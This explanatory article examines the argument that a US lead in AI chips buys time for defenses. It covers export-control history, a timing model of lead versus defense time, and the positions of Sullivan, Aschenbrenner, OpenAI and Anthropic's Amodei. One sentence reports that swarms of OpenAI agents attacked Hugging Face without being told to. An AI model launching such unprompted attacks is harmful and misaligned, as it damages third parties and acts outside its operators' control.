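# The defensive-lead argument for chip export controls and AI racing

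## What is the argument that a lead in AI chips buys time for defense?

The defensive-lead argument is that the United States and its allies should stay ahead of China in the chips that train and run artificial intelligence, so that they have time to build defenses against its dangers. Supporters expect the most capable AI systems to have dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone design a pathogen. They expect whoever has the most computing power to encounter those abilities first, and they want to use the months before others catch up to build protection. AI companies and US officials have used the argument to defend limits on chip sales to China and fast development at home. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, sets out the argument in full in its policy paper *2028* (2026). It hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months over Chinese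 developers by 2028, which it thinks would give democracies "breathing room" to set the rules for the technology.

### Compute, and the firms that supply it

Compute means computing power, which in practice comes from large numbers of specialized chips in data centers. Developers need it to train a model, which involves adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts its training data well. They also need it for every answer the finished model gives users, a stage called inference. With more chips, developers can therefore train a better model and run more copies of it.

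Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, need so much compute because performance has risen predictably with it, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every six months since 2010. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on compute to train GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 by 2023.

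Few firms can make AI chips. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. The most advanced factories depend on machines that print very fine circuit patterns with ultraviolet light. 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, notes that a single company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the best of these machines. The chips also need very fast memory that Chinese firms cannot yet make in sufficient quantity.

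Export controls are government limits on selling goods abroad. The US and Dutch governments have blocked sales of ASML's most advanced machines to China since 2019. US rules have banned sales of the fast memory used in AI chips since December 2024, and other US rules restrict the highest-end AI chips. When Anthropic published its paper in May 2026, the controls had a large gap because they covered only sales, so a Chinese firm could still rent the same chips in a data center in Southeast Asia.

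### How capabilities spread

No developer keeps a capability to itself for long. In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers and reasoning. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic says that the Chinese company Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. Some developers also publish their models' parameters. Anyone can download these open-weight models, run them, and remove their safeguards, and the developer cannot take them back.

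AI capabilities also spread through independent work, because researchers everywhere know the core techniques and the cost of achieving a given result keeps falling. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Pilz and colleagues model this fall in cost. A developer invests *i* dollars in training compute. Hardware turns the dollars into operations, f_h(*i*), and algorithms turn the operations into performance, so that *p* = f_a(f_h(*i*)). Both functions rise with time, as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. A given performance therefore costs less each year (the "access effect"), so smaller developers keep reaching old capabilities. A given budget also buys more performance each year (the "performance effect"), so the biggest spenders keep finding new capabilities.

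By the same reasoning, a lead in chips gives a lead in time. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given accuracy about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. At that rate, a developer with an eighth of the leader's compute would need three halvings, or 27 months, to match the leader's result. This is only an illustration, because the rate comes from one field and the calculation leaves out cheaper chips, growing budgets and copying, all of which can change the wait.

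### The premises

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. Dangerous capabilities appear first in frontier models.
2. Compute largely decides which developers reach the frontier first.
3. Export controls hold back China's compute and so preserve the gap between its best models and those of the US and its allies.
4. The gap gives defenders time, because for some months they know what attackers will soon be able to do and attackers cannot yet do it.
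5. Democracies will use that time to build and deploy defenses.

If all five are true, chip controls make people safer, and not only richer or better armed.

Dangerous abilities such as automated hacking probably require high performance, so the developers that spend the most should reach them first. Pilz and colleagues note exceptions. Some specialized biological models need little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. A developer may also miss a dangerous ability in its own model, so that it is discovered only after release, when attackers have the model too. Part of the lead has then passed before defenders knew to start work.

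The argument depends heavily on compute being hard to replace. Chinese labs have talented researchers, plenty of data and cheap energy, and some observers expect a shortage of chips to push them toward more efficient methods. Anthropic replies that better algorithms multiply compute rather than replace it, and that finding them takes many experiments, which require chips. On this view, a lead in compute grows over time, and faster as AI systems take over some of the research. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* takes the contrary view. It argues that nuclear weapons have a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium, that a state can hardly get around, whereas AI has no equivalent and a hostile state can match frontier capabilities within months.

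Anthropic concedes that Chinese models are not far behind American ones despite export controls. It attributes this to Chinese researchers' talent, smuggled and rented chips, and distillation, and so asks for tighter rules. If distillation and smuggling explain most of China's progress, the US can widen the gap by stopping them, but enforcement can do little about progress that comes from skill.

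Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, uses the term "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* for the time defenders have to prepare. She separates two aims that chip controls might serve. The first is to limit who can build the world-class computing clusters behind frontier models, and controls are a plausible tool for that. The second is to keep a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, away from everyone. She thinks controls are useless for this because the ability needs less and less computing power, until it runs on a few chips in somebody's basement. The length of the lead thus depends on whether the attacker is a rival state's laboratory or a criminal waiting for a free model.

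Democracies may not use the time a chip lead buys to build defenses. Pilz and colleagues expect that large developers may not build defensive tools unprompted and that governments may have to contract them to do it. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a study of how to give cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers have, adds that leading organizations have strong reasons to adopt the newest tools, while less well-prepared operators of critical services do not. Some democracies may also benefit less than others. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the defensive benefit goes to those who can access, afford and operate the strongest systems. A country can face attackers armed with frontier models while its own defenders lack equivalent ones because of price, poor infrastructure or another state's export decision.

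### Three things a lead could be for

People who want a lead want it for different ends, and they often name several together.

One purpose of a lead is to build defenses first. Anthropic's example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and chain them into attacks without human help. Anthropic released it in April 2026 to selected partners only, and reports that Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A lead held for this purpose only has to last until users have installed the fixes. After that, a rival that gains the same skill can do less harm with it, and the leader could even share the fixes with that rival while losing little.

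Another reason to want a lead is to be able to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in April 2025 that export controls could create a "security buffer" for interpretability, research into what happens inside a model. With a lead of one or two years, democracies might "spend" part of it on making that research reliable before they build the most powerful systems. He thought rivalry would prevent any slowdown if the US and China reached that point together. In this argument the threat is the leader's own AI, which may be unsafe, and the leader gives up some of its lead to make it safer. By September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was calling outright for slower progress so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

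The remaining purpose of a lead is to prevail over the rival. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei expects powerful AI to become the main source of military and economic strength, and he compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He wants a coalition of democracies to share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. President Trump's version is that "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, quoted in Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). A state that wants a lead for this purpose never has a reason to give it up, because every month of it is worth keeping. The lead also looks threatening to the rival, which is how a security dilemma starts, where one state's efforts to protect itself make another less safe and both arm.

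The goals require different uses of the lead time, but they are easy to conflate because the same chip controls serve all of them. Amodei did so in a single sentence in 2025, when he proposed to use up part of the lead on safety "while still defeating our authoritarian adversaries". Simple algebra shows where the goals compete.

### The timing condition

Let L be the lead time, the number of months between a dangerous capability's first appearance in the leading country and its appearance in a rival's or a freely available model. Let D be the time that it takes to build a defense against that capability and put it into use. For that capability, the argument works only if

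D ≤ L.

D covers much more than invention. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the task as reducing the harm from a given spread of a capability, which can mean retraining a water utility's staff as well as writing software. Toner's examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and helping critical infrastructure operators rework their security. Institutions set the pace of such work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that medical AI systems that match human experts in research settings often need another three to five years to reach widespread use, because of approvals, integration and training. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) adds that these human timescales may not shorten when AI progress speeds up.

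For some capabilities D may have no finite value, in which case no lead is long enough. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may greatly favor the attacker. Even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a slightly worse model.

Now suppose that, before reaching the capability, the leader pauses its frontier work for P months to make its own models safe, while the rival continues at full speed. The rival arrives on the same date as before, but the leader arrives P months later. The lead on that capability shrinks to L − P, so the condition becomes D ≤ L − P and the leader's defenders have P fewer months.

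In an example with invented numbers, a leading laboratory is due in month 10 to train a model that can break into the control software of electricity grids. Its rival is 12 months behind. Engineers would need three months to find and fix the flaws, and utilities would need another six to install the fixes, so D is 9.

| Invented case | Leader has the capability | Rival has it | Defense in place | Result |
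|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | month 10 | month 22 | month 19 | 3 months to spare |
| Leader pauses 5 months, rival does not slow | month 15 | month 22 | month 24 | grids exposed for 2 months |
| Leader pauses 5 months, rival slows by 3 | month 15 | month 25 | month 24 | 1 month to spare |

In the bottom row, the rival's delay of R months is added back to the lead, so the condition becomes D ≤ L − P + R. There is reason to think R is above zero. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese labs to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream, because they learn from American models, published ideas and proven shortcuts and have less to follow when the Americans slow. A lead in compute may also last longer than a lead of a few months in research. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, attributes the American edge more to having about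 nine times China's AI compute than to being a few months ahead in research.

The timing of the pause also matters. If the laboratory in the example stops in month 10, after reaching the capability, defenders keep their full 12 months on the grid problem, but the lead on the next dangerous capability shrinks. If it finishes the model and delays only the public release, it can give defenders the model at once, and the rival gets nothing new to distill in the meantime. Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer, which are starting defensive work early, when tests show that a capability is near, and delaying the capability's spread.

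If the rival never slows and there is no early warning, the longest pause that still leaves the grids safe is L − D, or three months in the example. A government that wants the lead to beat its rival would count even that pause as a loss.

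## Who makes the argument, and what does each say the lead is for?

US officials began seeking the largest possible lead in chips in 2022, for military and economic strength. People who had worked at frontier AI companies later proposed using up part of the lead to work on safety, an idea that became Anthropic's main theme only in 2026. Few of these advocates describe the defenses that the extra time would produce.

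### Sullivan's change of goal

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in a September 2022 speech that the US had until then kept to a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. For advanced chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible".

The difference between the two goals grows every year. As a hypothetical example, suppose each chip generation doubles performance and the US lets a rival buy chips two generations old. The rival's chips stay a quarter as fast as the best ones. If the US instead freezes the limit at today's level, then after four more generations the best chips are 64 times as fast as those the rival can buy. The rival can avoid falling that far behind only by making better chips itself, or by smuggling or renting them.

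Sullivan called computing technologies, including AI, "force multipliers" because progress in them speeds up progress in many other fields. He also pointed to the controls on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine, and thought such measures could weaken an adversary's army over time. He wanted a lead "as large as possible" in order to prevail, and set no size at which it would be large enough. He did not argue that a lead would give anyone time to prepare for dangerous AI. The Biden administration issued its first broad chip controls three weeks later.

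### Aschenbrenner, OpenAI and the AI Action Plan

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described another use for the lead in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and then make many years of progress in about one. He thought the first country to reach that point would gain a decisive military advantage, which he compared to the American advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

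But he expected that year to be the most dangerous one, since researchers would have little time to check whether each new system was safe. A two-year lead would let a country "cash in" some of that time to get safety right, but a two-month lead would be too short. He worried more about spies than about chip sales, because a rival that steals a model or the research behind it immediately gains the leader's progress.

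A month later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote a *Washington Post* op-ed that presented the future as a choice between democratic and authoritarian AI. He warned that authoritarian governments would use a lead in AI to spy on their citizens and build new cyberweapons. He asked for better security at AI companies, more data centers, rules on exports and an international body to set norms. The cyber defenses he had in mind would protect the lead by stopping hackers from stealing models and training data, but would not defend hospitals or water utilities against attack.

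OpenAI went further in March 2025, when it responded to a White House request for public input on a national AI plan. It warned that the American lead was narrow and shrinking, then asked for relief from state AI laws, the right to train on copyrighted material, and export rules that would spread American AI abroad. All of these would also help its business. OpenAI was using the lead to argue for fewer limits on developers at home, which is hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's wish to use some of the lead to work on safety.

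The Trump administration published its plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. It opens with the president's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" and treats keeping advanced chips from adversaries as a matter of geostrategic competition and national security. The plan includes defensive measures, such as screening synthetic DNA orders and creating a center where companies can share information about AI security threats, but it does not present them as the reason for the lead or set a deadline for them that depends on how long the lead lasts.

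### Anthropic in 2024 and 2025

Dario Amodei's first plan for the lead was mainly military. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), an essay mostly about AI's benefits, he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, building quickly, and delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking machines. The coalition would then use AI to achieve military superiority (the "stick") and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that backed it (the "carrot"). He hoped that even the worst adversaries would eventually do better to accept the offer than to keep competing.

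After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones at what seemed a very low cost, many commentators concluded that chip controls had failed. Amodei defended the controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He argued that DeepSeek's low cost fitted the usual fall in training costs, and that developers spend such savings on better models, so cheaper training did not reduce the need for chips. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips.

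Amodei argued that if China could get those chips, the world would be bipolar, with powerful AI on both sides. Even with equal AI, China might take a commanding lead in everything else, because it could direct more talent and money to military uses and has a larger industrial base. If China could not get the chips, only the US and its allies would have such models, and the world would be unipolar, at least for a while. Since AI can help build better AI, they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. He said the aim was to keep China from "gaining military dominance", not to deny it the medical and scientific benefits of AI.

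This reasoning does not call for the leader to use up its lead. The unipolar world lasts only if the leader lets AI speed up its own research and keeps going, which is when a cautious developer would want to slow down. The January 2025 argument relied on this process to make the lead last. In September 2026 Amodei gave AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI as his first reason for slowing, and wrote that developers must pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

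In between, Anthropic was inconsistent about how the lead related to AI's risks. After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, it asked that the next summit focus on the need for democracies to keep the lead, the risks of AI and economic change, listing the lead and the risks as separate topics. In April Amodei connected the two in his proposal for a "security buffer". By October, in a statement on American AI leadership answering the company's critics, he was again writing simply of an America that "advances and secures its lead". That December, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy and a former official in Biden's White House, argued to a Senate subcommittee for keeping advanced chips out of China.

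### A buffer, two scenarios and a coalition

In January, Amodei (2026) argued for the buffer again in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He accepted that no democracy would stop building AI while autocracies continued, but he thought that denying autocracies chips and chipmaking machines for a few years would let democracies build powerful AI more carefully and still comfortably win. He also wanted democracies to use AI for national defense in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. He worried about swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and AI that advises rulers on strategy. A lead gives its holder all four, so he was asking voters to watch their own government as well as China's.

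Anthropic's *2028*, from May, compares a future with a large lead to one without. In the first scenario, US policymakers have closed the loopholes in the controls and won a lead of 12 to 24 months, which is still growing. When an American lab releases a model that is as large a jump as Mythos Preview was in 2026, Chinese labs cannot match it until 2029 or 2030. Security staff in government and industry use the best models to fix weak points in their networks. The lead also deters aggression, attracts partners and gives Washington leverage over Beijing on trade and AI governance.

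In the second scenario, the US has not tightened its rules, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China's government and companies deploy these models faster than democracies do. Its military hackers gain access to infrastructure in most countries, and cheap data centers from Huawei and Alibaba spread through poorer countries. Democracies get no security advantage from AI "despite having developed the technology first".

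Anthropic gives the lead all three purposes here. The work on networks is defense, while deterrence, leverage and market share are ways of prevailing. The third purpose is caution. Anthropic argues that if American and Chinese labs are equally advanced, companies on both sides will feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It adds that Chinese labs are less careful to begin with, since only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety test results as of 2025.

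Anthropic's comparison pairs good policy with a large lead and bad policy with a small one, which makes it less informative than it looks. It leaves out a future in which the US tightens its controls and China catches up anyway, and one in which the US has its two-year lead but utilities never install the fixes. The second omission matters more for the defensive argument, because in Anthropic's own bad scenario part of the harm comes from slow adoption in democracies, which no chip rule can solve. The company also expects a government to put a new capability into military use "in weeks, not years", and few defenders of power grids or hospitals work that fast.

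A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei described in more detail the coalition he had sketched in 2024. Members would share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would also adopt compatible safety rules for biological, cyber and autonomy risks, so that a company could meet one set of standards in every member country. They would defend each other, share AI's economic benefits and reject AI-powered repression, while each kept its full sovereignty. The coalition would begin with democracies and admit other countries that met its standards, and Amodei hoped the whole world would eventually join.

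The common safety rules are the main addition to the 2024 version, and they serve caution as well as strength. If every member tests its models to the same standard, none can win business by testing less. But to join, countries would have to give up AI-driven repression, which Anthropic accuses the Chinese government of practicing, so China would have to change how it is governed before it could buy the best chips. That might take decades, or never happen, and nothing in the plan relaxes the controls once defenses are ready. Amodei says the aim is to "contain and outcompete" countries that stay outside.

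### A lead to spend on slowing down

By September 2026, Amodei wanted the lead mostly because it would give room to slow down. Swarms of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer without being told to, and he thought a more capable swarm could do enormous damage within 6 to 12 months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he hoped that slower progress would gain a year or two before models reached critical levels.

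Amodei wrote that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. He argued that democracies should therefore keep the lead "as large as possible", to have "the breathing room we need in order to pace effectively". Sullivan had called for a large lead in almost the same words four years earlier, but for a different purpose. In Anthropic's *2028*, "breathing room" had meant time for democracies to write the rules for AI, while Amodei used it to mean time for them to make their own models safe.

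According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei backed limits on chips and chipmaking equipment for China and stronger protection against the theft and distillation of American models. He also proposed talks with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* finds an unresolved tension in asking the US to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two goals are compatible if tighter controls delay China by as many months as the US pauses, so Amodei's plan depends on whether controls can produce that delay on demand.

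Amodei took the same position on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected a halt to AI development, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but wanted to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous stretch safely. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek press account, he argued that stricter export controls would preserve the American lead and so give companies room to develop their models more carefully. He asked Congress to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to cut off China's remote access to data centers.

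Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei's view that this is a long delay when leading American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". The buffer argument doesn't address this competition, since a lead over China relieves American companies only of pressure from China, so Amodei also has to ask for laws that bind all of them.

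Amodei's emphasis moved from military dominance in January 2025 to caution in late 2026, but he did not drop the older purpose. The September essay still contains strong language about China, and in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026) a freelance policy adviser objects to phrases such as "grave danger" and "militarily existential". Aschenbrenner had already suggested using a lead for safety in 2024.

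Officials agree with Amodei on chip controls, but not on using up any of the lead. President Trump still spoke of winning in September 2026, and The New Indian Express quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter".

The supporters also disagree about how large a lead the US would need before it could slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes a visit to Washington where several people told her that stricter controls would make the US more comfortable with slowing down. She asked how far ahead would be far enough, and none of them had a clear answer. She concluded that for most of them the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against any limit on the speed of AI development. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts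 that the US cannot just stop while China continues, but complains that Amodei never establishes which capabilities the lead must cover or how long it must last.

### Which defenses?

A lead kept for defense ought to come with a list of defenses, and the advocates' lists are short.

| Text | Stated use of the lead | Defenses against AI-enabled attack |
|---|---|---|
| *Winning the Race*, July 2025 | Dominance in technology | DNA-order screening, sharing of threat information |
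| *The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026 | Building AI carefully and still beating autocracies | Early detection of outbreaks, air purification, faster vaccines, protective equipment |
| *2028*, May 2026 | Setting rules, deterrence, bargaining power, less pressure to cut corners | AI tools that help security staff close holes in networks |
| *Policy on the AI Exponential*, June 2026 | Strength of the democratic coalition | AI-led cyber defenses, in a list with drones, weapons-related research and intelligence |
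| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026 | Room to slow down | Mainly safety work on the developers' own models |

Amodei's January list is the most useful one for a health ministry, but it comes from his discussion of biological weapons. He argues for chip controls elsewhere in the essay, where his subject is dictatorship. He does not estimate how long the vaccines or air filters would take, so a reader cannot tell whether a given lead would be long enough. Anthropic's *2028* estimates the lead (L) but not how long the work on networks would take (D).

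Of the goods on Amodei's June list for the coalition to produce together, only the cyber defenses are plainly protective. He also concedes in a footnote that attackers have a strong advantage in biology, much as Pilz and colleagues warned. The chip argument is therefore weakest for biological attacks, the danger that could kill the most people.

Advocates could answer that nobody can list defenses against capabilities that do not exist yet, which is fair up to a point. In his November essay, Amodei answers more generally that advanced AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. That may well be right, but a defense that depends on running a stronger model than the attacker's fails once the attacker has an equal one. A patched power grid stays patched after a rival catches up, but with this kind of defense the leader can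 never let a rival catch up.

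## Has US chip export policy followed the argument?

US chip policy has followed the defensive-lead argument only in part. Some rules gave the United States the kind of lead Anthropic wants, but officials justified them mainly by pointing to China's military, and since 2025 the government has also licensed sales of good chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. Policymakers can seek a maximal lead by holding China at a fixed level while American chips improve, or a limited lead by letting China buy chips somewhat behind the best. They can also put trade first and treat the sales themselves as a benefit.

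### The October 2022 controls and their sequels

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which exports need a license. In October 2022, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced license requirements for advanced AI chips going to China, goods bound for Chinese supercomputers, and machines that could equip advanced Chinese chip factories. Officials were to review most requests under a "presumption of denial", meaning that they refuse unless the applicant gives a strong reason not to.

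BIS gave military reasons for the controls. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, to speed up military decisions and to track its own citizens. The controls covered the whole country because China deliberately merges civilian and military research, so a seller often can't tell where a product will end up. A week later, BIS officials said at a public briefing that they wanted to "maintain as large of a lead as possible", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's summary, *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022). The phrase came from Sullivan's speech.

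The 2022 limits covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia soon made versions for China with slower connections, the A800 and H800, and kept selling. A year later BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, BIS replaced the connection speed test with tests of total processing performance (TPP) and performance density.

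TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimeters

The strictest limits apply to data-center chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Its density is about 19. If Nvidia cut an H100 into four, each piece would have a TPP of about 3,950, which is below the first threshold, but its density would still be 19, so the second rule would cover it. The trade publication Export Compliance Daily quotes BIS as wanting to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips".

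The 2023 update also covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad and extended the license requirement to many other countries, though officials would normally approve sales to local buyers there. In December 2024 BIS added the fast memory that AI chips need to the controls. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024) describes the aims as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry.

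All of these rules set fixed limits and so served the goal of a maximal lead. BIS tried to contain the commercial damage, and described its approach as "calibrated" and focused on cutting-edge technology. Whatever reasons BIS gave, the rules also served the aim of the defensive argument, because keeping chips from a country's army also keeps them from its AI companies. But BIS did not connect the lead to any protective work at home, and it did not say how good defenses would have to be before it relaxed the controls.

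### The AI Diffusion rule

A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world with the AI Diffusion rule. Eighteen close allies could keep buying chips freely, while countries under a US arms embargo, including China, could buy almost none. Most other countries faced a cap of 790 million TPP each through 2027, about 50,000 H100s, although trusted data center operators could get approval for more. The rule also required licenses to export the parameters of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations.

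This rule also aimed at a maximal lead, but it came closer to the defensive argument than the earlier ones. The Biden White House presented it partly as protection against AI that could support cyberattacks or help build weapons of mass destruction. Its control on parameters also addressed the loss of finished models, a worry of Aschenbrenner's that chip limits can't prevent.

The caps also applied to friendly countries, which protested, as did the chip industry. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The replacement took 18 months. In the meantime, the gap for rented chips appeared to stay open. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces the gap to the 2023 update, which barred shipping chips to third countries "for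 an entity" headquartered in China but did not expressly address data centers that keep the chips and sell only their computing time.

### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 update. Its TPP was 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which a lower tier of limits begins, but it had fast memory, which helps a model answer users quickly. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, because the chips might end up in Chinese supercomputers. Nvidia warned that it could lose up to $5.5 billion. In July the administration reversed its position and promised licenses, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales.

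The April decision favored the largest possible US lead, but the July decision reversed it for the sake of trade. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the reversal by saying the US should sell China enough chips to get its developers addicted to American technology, but not the best chips.

On December 8, 2025, President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the government, according to JD Supra (2026), a legal news site. BIS carried out the decision in January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. The TPP limit is more than four times the 2023 limit of 4,800. The figures below come from the makers' published specifications.

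| Chip | TPP, approximate | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | Licenses required from April 2025, promised from July |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | Case-by-case review from January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | Case-by-case review from January 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 to 40,000 | Presumption of denial |

BIS attached conditions. The seller must show that exports will not delay American customers' orders, an independent laboratory in the US must test the chips, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to US customers.

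Suppose American customers have bought a million H200s and a million Blackwells, and each Blackwell is worth 2.5 H200s. They have the equivalent of 3.5 million H200s, and the cap would allow China 500,000, a seventh as much. So the cap preserves a lead, but that lead depends on Americans continuing to buy newer chips, and the cap does not count the chips China makes itself. BIS wrote that it wanted to ensure China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". This is a much weaker goal than Sullivan's, because it would still be met if China drew level.

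The government's share of the money has no security purpose. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, and they must pass through the US for testing, where a tariff can apply. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that tariffs rose in parallel on chips defined by the same performance thresholds. Trump said the policy would support jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The H200 decision therefore served trade, provided the US kept a limited lead.

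### The case for selling older chips

The H200 policy had a strategic rationale as well as a commercial one. Its best-known advocates were Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI in 2025.

Critics of the controls assume that China will get computing power one way or another. They argue that if American firms can't sell there, Chinese companies have to buy from Huawei, whose AI chips are worse but improving. A ban therefore gives Huawei a protected market and the revenue to develop better chips. David Sacks said in 2025 that Chinese chip design was at most two years behind. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang called the controls a failure and said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to about 50 percent.

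Software makes the loss harder to reverse. Developers write AI programs with CUDA, Nvidia's set of programming tools, so moving to another maker's chips means rewriting and retesting their code. Huang often says that about half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese. If they all switch to Huawei, the open-weight models they publish will run best on Huawei's chips, and Huawei can sell those chips to the countries that adopt the models. If they stay with Nvidia, its chips remain the standard, and the US keeps the revenue and can still cut them off later.

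On this theory, the best chips still go to Americans first. China gets chips a generation or two old, which are good enough to keep its companies from switching away from American chips but too weak to let them overtake American companies. BIS (2026) summarized this theory when it published the H200 rule, quoting Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler's view that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

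### The hawks' reply

Supporters of tighter controls answer that Beijing set out to build its own chip industry years before 2022 and will keep funding it regardless of what Nvidia sells to China. They expect China to train models on American chips now and replace them with Huawei's as soon as it can.

The central disagreement is about whether supply or demand limits Huawei's sales. Suppose Chinese companies want the equivalent of a million H200s and Huawei's factories can make only 400,000. If Nvidia sells 300,000, Huawei still sells everything it makes, and China ends up with 700,000 instead of 400,000. But if Huawei could make the full million, Nvidia's 300,000 would replace Huawei's, and China's total would stay the same. The hawks are right about the first case, which better describes the present because China is still short of fast memory. Sacks and Huang are right about the second,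 which could become true if Chinese factories expand.

The dispute is also partly about timing. Selling chips shrinks the American lead today in the hope that Huawei will be weaker in the 2030s. That might make sense for someone who cares about long-run market share, but it is a bad choice for supporters of the defensive argument, who expect the most dangerous capabilities within a few years and want the US to be ahead then.

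The plan also needs Chinese buyers, and it didn't get many. By mid-January 2026 Sacks was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to a note in Roy (2026), *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*. Sacks's theory can't work if Beijing refuses to let its companies depend on American chips, although the rejection can also be read as support for the theory, since Beijing would hardly discourage purchases it thought harmless. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported on December 4, 2026 that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October.

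### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centers

The Trump administration's replacement for the AI Diffusion rule took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting around the chip controls through "remote computing arrangements" in third countries. Unusually, BIS also states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue it.

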